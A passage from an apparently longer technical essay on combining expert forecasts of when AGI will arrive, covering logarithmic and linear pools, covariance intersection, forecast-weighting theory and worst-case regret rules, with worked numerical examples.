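Correcting for double counting also leads to the logarithmic pool. Sharma, Tharmarasa and colleagues (2024), in *On Pooling-Based Track Fusion Strategies*, point out that multiplying two forecasts counts their common information twice. The exact remedy is to divide once by the distribution that the common information alone would support. That distribution is unknown here, so the pooler has to estimate it from the forecasts. If the estimate is p₁^(1−w) × p₂^w, the division leaves p₁^w × p₂^(1−w), which is the logarithmic pool. With n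 equally weighted forecasters, the independence product divides by the prior n − 1 times, and the logarithmic pool divides by the pool itself n − 1 times. Using the product therefore assumes that the forecasters share only the prior, while using the logarithmic pool assumes that they share as much information as the pool contains.

Unlike the linear pool, the logarithmic pool gives the same answer whether we update on news before or after pooling, as long as the forecasters agree on how strongly the news supports each arrival date. For example, if 2030 ends without AGI, the pooled probability of arrival by 2035 is 0.34 either way. The disadvantage is that the pooled answer depends slightly on how finely the forecasters divide up the dates, as we saw earlier.

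The logarithmic pool can still be more confident than any of the forecasters. Suppose two forecasters both give 0.50 to 2031–2035. One gives 0.49 to earlier dates and 0.01 to later ones, and the other does the reverse. With equal weights, the linear pool leaves 2031–2035 at 0.50, but the logarithmic pool raises it to 0.78 because each forecaster has nearly ruled out the dates to which the other gave 0.49. This increase is reasonable if both had evidence for their low probabilities. If they were only careless about small probabilities, it is false narrowing, which weights that sum to one do not prevent.

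### Covariance intersection

Engineers have had a version of this pool since 1997, when Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published the rule known as covariance intersection. Their problem resembles that of forecasters who read each other. A tracking station passes its estimate to its neighbours, they combine it with their own and pass on the result, and the station's original measurement may come back to it looking like new evidence. For two estimates with means μ₁ and μ₂ and variances σ₁² and σ₂², and a weight w between 0 and 1, the rule gives

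1/σ² = w/σ₁² + (1 − w)/σ₂²

μ = σ² × [w μ₁/σ₁² + (1 − w) μ₂/σ₂²]

Covariance intersection is the logarithmic pool for normal distributions. Raising a normal distribution to the power w and renormalizing it leaves the mean unchanged and divides the variance by w. Covariance intersection therefore widens each forecast and then multiplies the forecasts as if they were independent.

The guarantee is that the claimed variance σ² is never smaller than the expected squared error of the pooled date, whatever the correlation. It holds if each forecaster's stated variance is at least as large as her own expected squared error. The proof is short. Let e₁ and e₂ now be the errors of the two dates, and let k = wσ²/σ₁² be the share of the first date in the pooled date, so that 1 − k = (1 − w)σ²/σ₂². Squaring is a convex function, so for any two errors

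[k e₁ + (1 − k) e₂]² ≤ k² e₁²/w + (1 − k)² e₂²/(1 − w)

If we take expected values and replace the expected squared errors with σ₁² and σ₂², the right-hand side equals σ². This calculation doesn't use the correlation. *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (2025) proves more generally that, for any number of estimates, dividing each source's stated covariance by its weight gives a bound on the true joint covariance matrix of the errors.

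This example uses the two forecasts from the discussion of averaging, one centred on 2034 with a standard deviation of 4 years and the other on 2040 with a standard deviation of 8 years, and assumes the prior is flat enough to ignore. The last column below gives each pooled date's typical error if the two forecasters' errors are perfectly correlated, which is the worst case.

| | Pooled date | Claimed standard deviation | Typical error, worst case |
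|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming independence | 2035.2 | 3.58 | 4.80 |
| Covariance intersection, equal weights | 2035.2 | 5.06 | 4.80 |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 2037.0 | 7.00 | 6.00 |

The first two rules give the same date and differ only in how much uncertainty they attach to it. If the errors are normal and perfectly correlated, a 95% interval calculated under independence would contain the true date only 86% of the time. Even a correlation of 0.5 raises the typical error from 3.58 to 4.2 years. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (Graf, 2026) gives a simpler case of two estimates, each with a variance of 1. Treating them as independent halves the variance, while covariance intersection leaves it at 1 because the second estimate may be a copy of the first.

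Nobody can improve on this guarantee without knowing something about the correlation. Trumpf, Zamani and Manzie (2025), in *Conservative fusion of unbiased partial state estimates*, consider every rule that combines two unbiased estimates linearly and never understates the variance of the result, whatever the correlation. They prove that covariance intersection, with a suitable weight, gives the smallest stated variance of any such rule. For forecasts of a single date, the best choice is to put all the weight on the more precise forecast, so equal weights are not optimal by this standard.

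However, the rule gains nothing from independent evidence. *State Estimation* (2026) calls covariance intersection pessimistic for the same reason. If the errors in the example are unrelated, the claimed standard deviation is about 40% larger than it needs to be.

A more serious weakness for AGI forecasting, which Li and colleagues point out, is that the spread of the pooled forecast does not depend on how far apart the forecasters' dates are. If the second forecaster had said 2100 instead of 2040, covariance intersection would give 2047.2, still with a standard deviation of 5.06 years. Both forecasters would find that date surprising. The linear pool would give 2067 with a standard deviation of 34 years, which at least shows that something is wrong.

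The guarantee also fails when forecasters are overconfident. Suppose the first forecaster states a standard deviation of 4 years but typically misses by 10. The pooled date's typical error can then reach 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6 years, almost twice the pooled standard deviation. The linear pool's standard deviation of 7 years would also be too small here, since its typical error could reach 9 years, although Sharma and colleagues credit the arithmetic average with staying consistent even when one input is not.

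Li and colleagues mention one remedy, which is to use weights that sum to less than one. If they sum to a half, every claimed variance doubles, and the 5.06 years become 7.2. Pooling identical forecasts then produces a wider forecast than the originals, which is appropriate if all of the forecasters are overconfident but otherwise discards information.

### What "conservative" means

The guarantee above uses the covariance definition of conservativeness, which requires the claimed variance to be at least as large as the expected squared error. Lubold and Taylor (2019), in *Formal Definitions of Conservative PDFs*, argue that this definition works well for normal distributions but poorly for others. Suppose the correct combination is a normal distribution centred on 2039 with a standard deviation of 8 years. A pool split evenly between narrow peaks at 2028 and 2050, each with a standard deviation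 of 1 year, would meet the definition because its overall standard deviation is 11 years. It would do so even though it gives almost no probability to 2034–2044, a decade to which the correct combination gives nearly half.

Other definitions use entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, regardless of which outcomes receive it. They require a conservative pool to have at least as much entropy as the correct combination. This requirement is too weak by itself. In the running example, if C has seen all the evidence, the correct combination is C's forecast, which has an entropy of 1.17. The logarithmic pool meets the requirement with an entropy of 1.37, but it more than doubles C's probability of arrival by 2035.

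Some researchers have therefore added a condition to the entropy requirement. One version requires the gain in entropy to exceed the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Lubold and Taylor show that this still allows some bad forecasts of two quantities. If the correct standard deviations are 2 and 1, a forecast with standard deviations of 1.5 and 3 passes, although it is overconfident about the first quantity. Another version requires the pool to rank all outcomes by likelihood in the same order as the correct combination, which rules out many forecasts that are obviously cautious enough.

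Lubold and Taylor's own definition uses minimum-volume sets, which for 90% means the smallest set of dates that has at least a 90% probability. A pool is strictly conservative if, at every level from 0% to 100%, its minimum-volume set contains that of the correct combination. This fits the ordinary idea of caution, since anyone who prepares for the pool's 90% set has also prepared for the correct one.

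No pooling rule can guarantee it without knowing what information the forecasters share. The guarantee would require the pool and the correct combination to have the same peak, because the sets shrink to the most likely date as the level falls towards zero. With the forecasts for 2034 and 2040, the correct peak is 2035.2 if the forecasters share nothing. If the second forecaster knows only things that the first also knows, the correct combination is the first forecast, which peaks at 2034. The published forecasts are identical in both cases, so a rule that uses only the forecasts gives the same peak in both and must be wrong in at least one.

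Lubold and Taylor therefore propose a weaker definition that applies only to sufficiently large sets. At every probability level above some threshold, the pool must give the correct combination's set no more than that probability, and the correct combination must give the pool's set at least that probability. The pool must also give some probability to every outcome that is possible under the correct combination. Their example is equivalent to a correct combination centred on 2034 with a standard deviation of 4 years and a pool centred on 2038 with a standard deviation of 6 years. The pool is not strictly conservative because the peaks differ, but it meets the weaker definition for sets with a probability above about two thirds.

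Both the linear and the logarithmic pool are weakly conservative if three assumptions hold. Every forecast must give some probability to all values. Each forecast must also be the product of a common part and a private part, and the correct combination must be the product of all the private parts and the common part, with the common part counted only once. The proof is that multiplying all the private parts together makes the correct combination's tails shrink faster than either pool's, so beyond some point both pools always give more probability than the correct combination.

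This is much less reassuring than the covariance guarantee. The threshold can be arbitrarily close to 100%, so the protection might apply only to ranges of 99.9% or more. The same result covers a family of other averages, including those that take the highest or lowest probability anyone gave to each date and rescale. The definition therefore can't help anyone choose between the linear and logarithmic pools.

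AGI forecasts don't fit the assumptions well either. AGI can't arrive in the past, and the forecasts include "never", which is not a date. The proof also requires each forecaster's private evidence to make distant dates vanishingly unlikely, but in the running example, A's evidence only divides the probability of "later or never" by 4. Lubold and Taylor leave evidence of this kind, and distributions with a limited range, to future work.

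### Small probabilities and vetoes

The linear and logarithmic pools nearly agree in the running example because no forecaster gave any date range a very small probability. Suppose A becomes more confident and changes her forecast from 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 to 0.45, 0.34, 0.20 and 0.01, while B and C still give "later or never" 0.15 and 0.40. The probability of "later or never" falls from 0.217 to 0.187 in the linear pool and from 0.208 to 0.106 in the logarithmic pool. If A then moves another 0.009 from "later or never" to 2027–2030, leaving only 0.001, the linear pool's probability hardly changes, at 0.184, but the logarithmic pool's halves again to 0.052.

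If a forecaster with positive weight assigns zero probability to a date range, the logarithmic pool does too, however small her weight and however many other forecasters disagree. The pool's log loss is infinite if AGI arrives in that range. Later evidence can't correct the mistake, because updating multiplies the existing probability, which is zero. If two forecasters with positive weight are certain of non-overlapping ranges, the weighted geometric mean is zero for every range, so it can't be normalized and the pool doesn't exist.

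The veto is sometimes correct. If A has evidence that rules out a date, nobody who has seen it should give that date any probability, and the independence product would also give it zero. But a zero in an AGI forecast is more likely to come from rounding, or from a simulation in which no run landed on that date.

A pooler can remove the zeros by mixing a little of the prior into each forecast, but the result then depends on how much is mixed in. Suppose A's forecast is 0.45, 0.35, 0.20 and 0. Replacing 1% of her forecast with the prior gives a pooled probability of 0.080 for "later or never", and replacing 0.1% gives 0.039. Neither amount is obviously better, yet the choice changes the pooled probability by a factor of two. The same choice has little effect on the linear pool.

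A single very low probability can pull the logarithmic pool down much further than a single high probability can pull it up. In the earlier example, where nine forecasters gave AGI next year a 0.1% chance and a tenth gave it 30%, the linear pool gives 3.1% and the logarithmic pool gives 0.18%. The lower figure is better if the tenth forecaster is a crank, but much worse if she is the only one who has seen an alarming new result.

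### How the scoring rule determines the pool

The choice between the two pools depends partly on how much small probabilities matter, though neither pool handles them better in every respect. A scoring rule assigns points to a forecast based on the outcome, and it is proper if forecasters maximise their expected score by reporting what they believe. The logarithmic score is log loss with the sign reversed. The quadratic score is twice the probability given to what happened, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in the forecast. Neyman and Roughgarden write that choosing the logarithmic score means judging 0.01 and 0.001 to be quite different, whereas they are very similar under the quadratic score.

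They show that each of these scores leads to its own pool. Let S(p) be the score that someone expects if they believe and report the distribution p. Its gradient measures how quickly the expected score changes with the probability of each date range. Their pool is the distribution whose gradient is the weighted average of the forecasters' gradients. For the quadratic score, the gradient is 2p(t), so we average the probabilities and get the linear pool. For the logarithmic score, the gradient is ln p(t) + 1, so we average the logarithms and get the logarithmic pool.

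Each pool guarantees the largest improvement, under its own score, over picking a forecaster at random according to the weights. Neyman and Roughgarden imagine an agent who must submit a forecast and is paid its score. The agent consults several experts and pays each one that expert's own score multiplied by the expert's weight. Reporting the pool that matches the score gives the agent the highest profit she can be sure of. This profit is the same whatever the outcome, and it is positive unless all the experts agree. The table shows the improvement over a random forecaster in the original running example.

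| If AGI arrives in | Logarithmic score: linear pool | Logarithmic score: logarithmic pool | Quadratic score: linear pool | Quadratic score: logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 0.319 | 0.136 | 0.051 | −0.038 |
| 2031–2035 | 0.049 | 0.136 | 0.051 | 0.091 |
| 2036–2050 | 0.043 | 0.136 | 0.051 | 0.101 |
| Later or never | 0.176 | 0.136 | 0.051 | 0.029 |

Under the logarithmic score, the pool's improvement is −ln Z for every date range, because the logarithm of G(t) is by definition the average of the logarithms of the forecasters' probabilities minus ln Z. In the example, Z is 0.873, so the improvement is 0.136. The linear pool's improvement on this score falls as low as 0.043. Under the quadratic score, however, the logarithmic pool does worse than a random forecaster if AGI arrives in 2027–2030.

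The theorem takes the forecasts as given, so it needs no assumption about dependence. But a forecaster chosen at random is an easy benchmark to beat, and the logarithmic pool has no equivalent of the linear pool's guarantee relative to the best forecaster. If A gives "later or never" a probability of 0.001 and AGI has not arrived by 2050, the logarithmic pool's loss exceeds C's by 2.04, well above the linear pool's limit of 1.10. Someone who chooses the logarithmic score because small probabilities matter to her therefore gets a pool whose loss can rise sharply because of one forecaster's careless 0.001.

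## Choosing weights when only individual accuracy is known

Both averaging rules need weights, and most of the examples so far have used equal ones. Suppose the pooler knows how accurate each forecaster is, but not how their errors are related. Suppose also that the earlier forecasts centred on 2034 and 2040 are both unbiased, meaning their errors average to zero, and that the first typically misses by 4 years and the second by 8. The pooler gives the first forecast a weight of w and the second a weight of 1 − w.

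### The classical formula

If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the pooled date's error is

V = 16w² + 64(1 − w)² + 64ρw(1 − w)

The weight that makes this smallest is

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂) = (64 − 32ρ) ÷ (80 − 64ρ)

Economists trace this formula to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger, and physicists call the result the best linear unbiased estimate. The formula works well if ρ is known, and the table shows what happens when the pooler has to guess it. Its last two columns give the pooled date's typical error if the true correlation is 0 or 0.5.

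| Assumed correlation | Weight on the weaker forecast | Pooled date | Claimed standard deviation | Typical error if ρ = 0 | Typical error if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 2035.2 | 3.58 | 3.58 | 4.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.11 | 2034.6 | 3.91 | 3.68 | 4.07 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2034.0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.8 | −0.33 | 2032.0 | 3.58 | 5.96 | 4.62 |
| 0.9 | −0.57 | 2030.6 | 2.95 | 7.77 | 5.63 |

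At an assumed correlation of 0.8, the formula gives the weaker forecast a weight of −0.33, and the pooled date is earlier than either forecaster's. It is also three years earlier than the pooled date under independence, yet the formula gives both dates the same standard deviation. If the errors are in fact unrelated, the pooled date typically misses by almost 6 years, and the first forecast alone would have been a better choice.

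Negative weights can make sense. Suppose both forecasters have made the same mistake, and it shifts the second forecast exactly twice as far as the first. The 6-year gap between their dates then equals the first forecaster's error, so the true date is 2028. The weaker forecast is useful here because it lets the pooler work out the size of the shared mistake. But the pooler has to know that the mistake is shared and that the ratio is two to one, and a small error in either assumption can move the date by years.

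Particle physicists face the same problem when they combine measurements from different experiments. Valassi and Chierici (2013), in *Information and treatment of unknown correlations in the combination of measurements*, criticise the common practice of assuming a correlation of 100% and calling it conservative. As ρ rises from zero, the combined variance grows until ρ reaches σ₁/σ₂, which is 0.5 in the example. It then falls to zero at ρ = 1, which would mean knowing the date exactly. The most cautious assumption is therefore 0.5.

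Valassi and Chierici also consider errors that are only partly shared. If a common source of error accounts for 3 years of the first forecaster's typical miss and 5 years of the second's, treating that part as fully shared gives an overall correlation of 15/32, or 0.47, which is below the threshold where the weaker forecast's weight turns negative. If it accounts for 7 years of the second forecaster's miss, the overall correlation is 0.66 and the weaker forecast gets a negative weight. When nobody can measure the correlations, they suggest scaling them down until the combined variance is as large as possible, capping the covariances, or leaving some measurements out.

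### Minimising the worst case

A minimax rule chooses the weights whose largest possible error is smallest. At ρ = 0.5, the variance simplifies to

V = 16 + 48(1 − w)²

If the pooler can't rule out a correlation of 0.5, no choice of w guarantees a variance below 16. Putting all the weight on the first forecast gives a variance of 16 at any correlation, so this is the minimax choice, as it was for covariance intersection.

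If the pooler knows the correlation is at most 0.3, the worst case for weights between 0 and 1 is the highest correlation allowed, because the term containing ρ is never negative. The classical formula with ρ = 0.3 gives the better forecast a weight of 0.895, which reduces the worst-case error from 4 years to 3.91, or by about a month. If the pooler knows the correlation is at least 0.7, a weight of −0.18 on the weaker forecast guarantees a typical error of at most 3.85 years. With a negative weight, the worst case is the lowest correlation allowed. Knowing that the correlation is high can be as useful as knowing that it is low. Both gains are slight, though, and someone pooling AGI forecasts can't establish either bound.

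The result extends to any number of unbiased forecasters. If every correlation is possible, the worst case is that all the weighted errors point in the same direction, and the typical error is then

|w₁|σ₁ + |w₂|σ₂ + … + |wₙ|σₙ

With weights that sum to one, this can't be less than the smallest σ, and giving the best forecaster all the weight achieves that.

If the two forecasters are equally accurate, with a standard deviation of σ each, the variance becomes

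V = σ²[1 − 2w(1 − w)(1 − ρ)]

At ρ = 1, the variance is σ² for every weight from 0 to 1, so all non-negative weights tie in the worst case. At any lower correlation, equal weights (w = 1/2) give the smallest variance. With ten equally accurate forecasters and a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, equal weights reduce a typical error of 6 years to 4.4 years. Adding more forecasters with the same accuracy and correlation cannot reduce it below 4.2 years.

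The minimax rule is too sensitive to small differences in accuracy. If two forecasters' typical errors are 5.9 and 6.1 years and any correlation is possible, the rule gives the second forecaster no weight. Equal weights would raise the worst-case error by only 0.1 years, but would lower the error from 5.9 years to 5.2 if the correlation were 0.5. Most people would accept that trade, and would want to know the accuracies very precisely before refusing it.

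### The best-source theorem

The advice to rely on one source also holds for some decisions. In *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2026), de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin imagine a health agency writing guidelines for a new Covid treatment. Patients are equally likely to have Covid or flu. Treating a Covid patient is worth 30, treating a flu patient is worth −20, and not treating a patient is worth 0. One study found that 90% of Covid patients and 50% of flu patients have a cough. Another found that 50% of Covid patients and 90% of flu patients have a fever. Nobody has studied the two symptoms together.

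If the agency treats the patients who cough, the average value is ½ × (0.9 × 30 − 0.5 × 20) = 8.5. If it treats the patients without a fever, the average value is ½ × (0.5 × 30 − 0.1 × 20) = 6.5. If it treats everyone, the average value is 5.

Treating anyone who has a cough or no fever is worth 8.75 if the symptoms are independent given the disease, but only 7.5 if they overlap in the least helpful way. Treating only patients who have a cough and no fever is even riskier, since the value of that rule can fall to 5.

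No rule can guarantee more than 8.5. Suppose that everyone without a fever has a cough, which is consistent with both studies. Most patients with a cough and no fever then have Covid, so the agency should treat them. Patients with both symptoms are equally likely to have either disease, and treating them is still worthwhile at these payoffs. The remaining patients have a fever but no cough, and most of them have flu. Even someone who knew all this would treat exactly the patients who cough, so checking for fever would not change any decision.

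De Oliveira and colleagues prove that this holds for every problem with two states and two actions, whatever the number of sources. For each symptom, we can list the pairs of treatment rates (one for Covid patients, one for flu patients) achievable with that symptom alone. Under the worst correlation, using both symptoms can achieve only mixtures of pairs from the two lists. The payoff is linear in the treatment rates, so a mixture can't beat the best pair in it, and that pair needs only one symptom. If one source is strictly the best and every signal is possible in both states, any rule that uses a second source has a lower guarantee.

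With more actions, using several sources can give a higher guarantee. Suppose the agency also has a flu treatment, worth 30 for flu patients and −20 for Covid patients, and the values of the two treatments add up. Basing both treatments on the same symptom guarantees 8.5 + 6.5 = 15. Giving the Covid treatment to patients with a cough and the flu treatment to patients with a fever guarantees 8.5 + 8.5 = 17. Similarly, a planner choosing between a small, a medium and a large budget might rely on one forecaster for the step from small to medium and another for the step from medium to large. A forecaster who is fairly good at both steps but not the best at either adds nothing to the guarantee.

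With more than two states, the best source alone may not be enough, even if there are only two actions. Suppose one forecaster knows for certain whether AGI will arrive by 2030, and another knows for certain whether it will arrive by 2035. An investor considering an investment that pays off only if AGI arrives in 2031–2035 needs both forecasts, and together they show whether it will pay off, however the forecasters are correlated.

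Several of the paper's other results matter for AGI forecasting:

- Learning that the forecasters all drew on a common source doesn't narrow the range of possible correlations, because a common source can produce any of them. Discovering that everyone read the same METR report would not by itself improve the guarantee.
- The pooler loses nothing in the guarantee by seeing only the forecasters' probabilities instead of their raw evidence.
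- The theorem for two states and two actions still holds if the quality of each source is uncertain. The pooler should then choose the source with the best guaranteed value. If every source might be worthless, the best guarantee comes from ignoring them all, which in the example means treating everyone.

The theorem is about choosing actions, so it doesn't show that the best source's probability is the right one to publish. It also assumes that the planner fixes a rule before seeing the signals. As de Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge, this assumption suits a guideline for many patients better than a single decision made after seeing the signals. AGI forecasting is closer to the single decision.

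If all the sources are equally good, there is no best one to choose. In *A Random Dictator Is All You Need*, Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2025) consider forecasters of the same quality who each recommend one of two actions. They prove that, with enough forecasters, following one chosen at random is the only optimal rule under each of three standard worst-case criteria.

A majority vote can be much less accurate than a forecaster chosen at random. Suppose that each forecaster is right 60% of the time. In the worst case, they are all right together about 20% of the time, and just under half of them are right the rest of the time. The majority is then right only about 20% of the time. Choosing a forecaster at random gives 60% accuracy however the errors are related.

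### Simple averages against estimated weights

In fields with track records, forecasters can estimate the correlations and use the classical formula, but simple averages repeatedly outperform weights that are meant to be optimal. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute it to errors in estimating the weights from limited data. Their simulations and their reanalysis of an earlier study by Stock and Watson support both this explanation and the common advice to ignore the covariances when estimating weights, even though the covariances are how the formula accounts for dependence.

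*The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, 2016) gives a theoretical reason why a combination with estimated "optimal" weights may be worse than the simple average, or even than the original forecasts. The usual proof that the weights are optimal treats them as fixed numbers, but estimated weights vary with the data. This variation can bias the combination even if every forecast is unbiased, and it increases the variance.

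Some of the most direct evidence comes from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which collects quarterly forecasts of the US economy. Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, took forecasts of real GDP since 1980 and formed every group of three forecasters who had at least 15 quarters in common, which gave 9,015 groups. He estimated the optimal weights on the first two thirds of each group's record and tested them on the last third. Simple averaging did better than the estimated weights in more than half of the groups.

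Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, repeated the exercise with data from 1968 to 2019, keeping only groups with more than 40 quarters in common. Averaging beat the estimated weights in about half of the 6,648 groups, so even a decade of shared outcomes did not make the estimated weights reliably better. Many of these groups share members, so the counts are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent experiments would be.

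Elliott and Liao also give a formula by which estimating the weights is worthwhile if the optimal weights beat the simple average by more than (m − 1)/T, as a fraction of the optimal mean squared error, where m is the number of forecasters and T is the number of past outcomes. For three forecasters and 40 outcomes, the threshold is 5%. If two forecasters typically miss by 5 and 6 years and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, equal weights give a mean squared error 4.5% above the minimum, so estimating the weights would start to help after about 22 outcomes. This is a best case, because it assumes that the covariances never change.

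Equal weights did well in the survey partly because its forecasters were alike. The variances of their errors were similar, and only one of the 1,229 pairs that Elliott examined had negatively correlated errors. Equal weights are exactly optimal if every row of the covariance matrix has the same sum. They do much worse for forecasters as different as the pair in the example. With typical errors of 4 and 8 years and a correlation of 0.5, equal weights give a mean squared error of 28, against 16 for the better forecast alone.

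Equal weights can also do badly when forecasters form hidden groups. Elliott and Liao look for the correlations that make simple averaging do worst, assuming equal variances, no negative correlations and no negative optimal weights. In these worst cases, the best rule is to drop some forecasters and average the rest. Suppose two of ten equally accurate forecasters have unrelated errors, while the other eight nearly always agree and have a correlation of 0.5 with each of the two. The eight add nothing to the average of the two. If each forecaster typically misses by 6 years, the average of all ten misses by about 5.4 years and the average of the two by 4.2. A panel of AGI forecasters in which eight people had read the same report could easily look like this, but the pooler would have no data showing which two to keep.

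### When accuracy is unknown as well

The minimax weights and the best-source theorem both assume that the forecasters' accuracies are known. Nobody knows how accurate any forecaster is about AGI's arrival, for the same reason that nobody knows the correlations. The pooler can see how confident the forecasters are, but a narrow distribution is not necessarily a sign of accuracy.

This can go badly, as the running example shows. If each forecaster is calibrated, her expected log loss is the entropy of her own distribution, which is 1.17 for C, 1.28 for A and 1.35 for B. A pooler who assumed they were all calibrated would therefore adopt C's forecast and report a 0.20 probability of AGI by 2035. But the prior has an entropy of 1.25, so someone who had seen no evidence and repeated the prior would rank above A, whose evidence quadrupled the probability of arrival in 2027–2030.

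The same problem arises with dates. In the earlier case, one forecaster stated a standard deviation of 4 years but typically missed by 10. Relying on her alone gives a typical error of 10 years, while equal weights give one of at most 9.

There is a good argument for equal weights when the pooler can't tell which forecasters are more accurate. Suppose she knows that one of two forecasters typically misses by 4 years and the other by 8, but not which is which. If she gives one of them a weight of 0.7, that one may be the weaker forecaster, and the worst-case error is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8 years. With equal weights it is 6 years, whichever forecaster is better. Any other weights have a larger worst-case error, because they might give more weight to the weaker forecaster. Equal weights also minimise the worst-case error for any larger number of forecasters, and that error is then the average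 of their typical errors. This applies the same minimax principle that put all the weight on the best forecaster when the pooler could identify her.

That argument assumes the pooler knows nothing about who is better, which is rarely true. Most people would trust someone who has studied AI progress for years over someone who picked a date for a social media post, even if neither had a track record. Adding a third forecaster who typically misses by 20 years would weaken the equal-weights guarantee from 6 years to 10.7. The pooler therefore has to decide who belongs on the panel, and that decision can matter more than any later adjustment to the weights.

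Equal weights also can't correct a shared bias. All the calculations above assume that the forecasters' errors average to zero. If every forecaster is five years too early on average, so is every pool with weights that sum to one.

The evidence from economics only partly supports using equal weights for AGI forecasts. Elliott suggests that the survey's forecasters have similar accuracy because poor forecasters tend to stop taking part and users ignore poor methods. This can happen because outcomes arrive regularly, so a forecaster who keeps getting GDP wrong will find out within a few quarters. No one has yet left the pool of AGI forecasters because of an outcome, so their accuracy may vary much more, and equal weights may lose more accuracy than they do in economics.

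## Rules that minimise worst-case regret

Regret penalises a pooling rule for missing something the forecasters know between them, unlike the minimax criterion in the last section, which limited how large the pooled date's error could be. A rule's regret is its expected loss minus the expected loss of an imaginary omniscient forecaster, who knows the information structure and sees every signal. Worst-case regret is the largest value this difference can take.

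*Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2018) treats the choice of a rule as a game. The pooler sees only the forecasts. She has no track record for the forecasters and doesn't know their prior. She chooses a rule, and an adversary then picks the information structure on which that rule does worst. The forecasters are honest, share a prior, understand their own signals and update on them correctly.

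The game uses squared loss, which is (1 − x)² if the event happens and x² if it doesn't, for a forecast of x. Suppose the omniscient forecaster gives the event a probability of m and the rule gives it f. The expected difference in loss is

m(1 − f)² + (1 − m)f² − m(1 − m) = (f − m)²

Regret is therefore the average squared distance between the rule's probability and the omniscient forecaster's.

### Two forecasts of 0.5

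Suppose companies will build one of two chip designs and use one of two training methods, with all four combinations equally likely. Each design works with a different method, and AGI arrives by 2035 if and only if the design and method match. One forecaster knows the design and another knows the method. Each alone gives AGI by 2035 a probability of 0.5, but together they know whether it will arrive by then.

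Theorists call this the XOR example, after the "exclusive or" of logic. The pooler sees two forecasts of 0.5 whatever is going to happen, so her rule always gives the same probability, h. Its expected loss is

½(1 − h)² + ½h² = 0.25 + (h − 0.5)²

The omniscient forecaster's loss is zero, so every rule has a regret of at least 0.25 here. Always forecasting 0.5 gives a loss of exactly 0.25 whatever the outcome, so its regret can't exceed 0.25 under any information structure. Therefore no rule can have a lower worst-case regret than always forecasting 0.5, which ignores the forecasters.

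Averaging the forecasts has the same worst-case regret as always saying 0.5, so minimising worst-case regret gives no reason to prefer ignoring the forecasters. Repeating the prior has an expected loss of at most 0.25, and a forecaster who updates correctly has an expected loss no larger than that. The average of several forecasts has an expected loss no larger than the forecasters' average loss, so averaging also has a worst-case regret of 0.25.

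The omniscient forecaster may be an unfair rival, since nobody sees every signal. Arieli and colleagues also consider a rival who knows the information structure but sees only the forecasts. In the XOR example, this rival does no better than the pooler. But suppose each forecast is slightly above or slightly below 0.5, and the adversary chooses between two structures. In one, AGI arrives when the two forecasts match, and in the other when they differ. The rival knows which structure applies and is always right, while the pooler can do little better than forecast 0.5. As the forecasts approach 0.5, the pooler's regret again approaches 0.25.

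### When one forecaster knows everything the other knows

A pooler can do much better if she can rule out most information structures. Suppose she knows that one of two forecasters has all of the other's evidence and perhaps more, but doesn't know which one. Simple averaging does worst when one forecaster knows nothing and says 0.5, while the other knows the outcome and says 0 or 1. The average is then 0.25 or 0.75, which is 0.25 from the truth, so the regret is 0.25² = 0.0625.

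Always following the more extreme forecast is worse. Suppose one forecaster says 0.2 and a better-informed one says 0.7. The rule picks 0.2 because it is further from 0.5. Arieli and colleagues construct a case in which this mistake, or its mirror image, happens two times in seven, which gives a regret of at least 0.071.

The rule with the lowest worst-case regret, 0.0225, gives extreme forecasts more weight, but not all of it. It weights a forecast of x by 1 ÷ [x(1 − x)] if the two forecasts are within 0.4 of each other, and by the square root of that if they are further apart. In the worst case, the forecasters say 0.19 and 0.81 about 24% of the time. The pooler can't tell who knows more, so she can do no better than 0.5, which is 0.31 from the right answer. Her regret is therefore 0.24 × 0.31², or roughly 0.0225.

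The best rule differs much from averaging only when a forecast is near 0 or 1. In the running example, A gives AGI arrival by 2035 a probability of 0.70 and C gives it 0.20. Their average is 0.45, and the best rule gives 0.43. For forecasts of 0.50 and 0.99, the average is 0.745 and the best rule gives 0.91. Giving the second forecaster more weight is sensible if she has good evidence for her 0.99, as the game assumes. In practice, an AGI forecaster who was merely overconfident would also get most of the weight.

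### Independent evidence and an unknown prior

The independence product also requires the prior, so independence alone doesn't make the problem easy. For two forecasters, Arieli and colleagues use the average of the forecasts as the prior, which gives a worst-case regret of 0.0260. No rule can get below 0.0225 in this setting either.

Adding forecasters can increase worst-case regret. Suppose that a large crowd has independent evidence, and that three quarters of them give AGI by 2035 a probability of 0.75 while the rest give it 0.25. Their average forecast is 0.625. If they all started from a prior of 0.5, their evidence has on balance raised the probability, and in a large enough crowd this makes it nearly certain that AGI will arrive by 2035. If they all started from 0.7, their evidence has on balance lowered it, and AGI will almost certainly not arrive by then. Both cases can produce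 the same forecasts, so a pooler who doesn't know the prior can't tell which one holds.

Arieli and colleagues combine many cases like this to prove that worst-case regret approaches 0.25 as the number of independent forecasters grows. Their lower bound on the regret only rises above zero at about a thousand forecasters, so it is uninformative for a panel of ten. But the crowd example is still a warning for AGI forecasting, where few people state their priors. Even if we established that the forecasters' evidence was independent, we might not know which way it pointed.

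Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, assume the pooler knows even less. In their model, two forecasters have evidence about an underlying condition, such as whether current training methods will keep working. The condition affects the probability of AGI but doesn't determine whether AGI happens. The pooler doesn't know how likely the condition is, or how likely AGI is with or without it.

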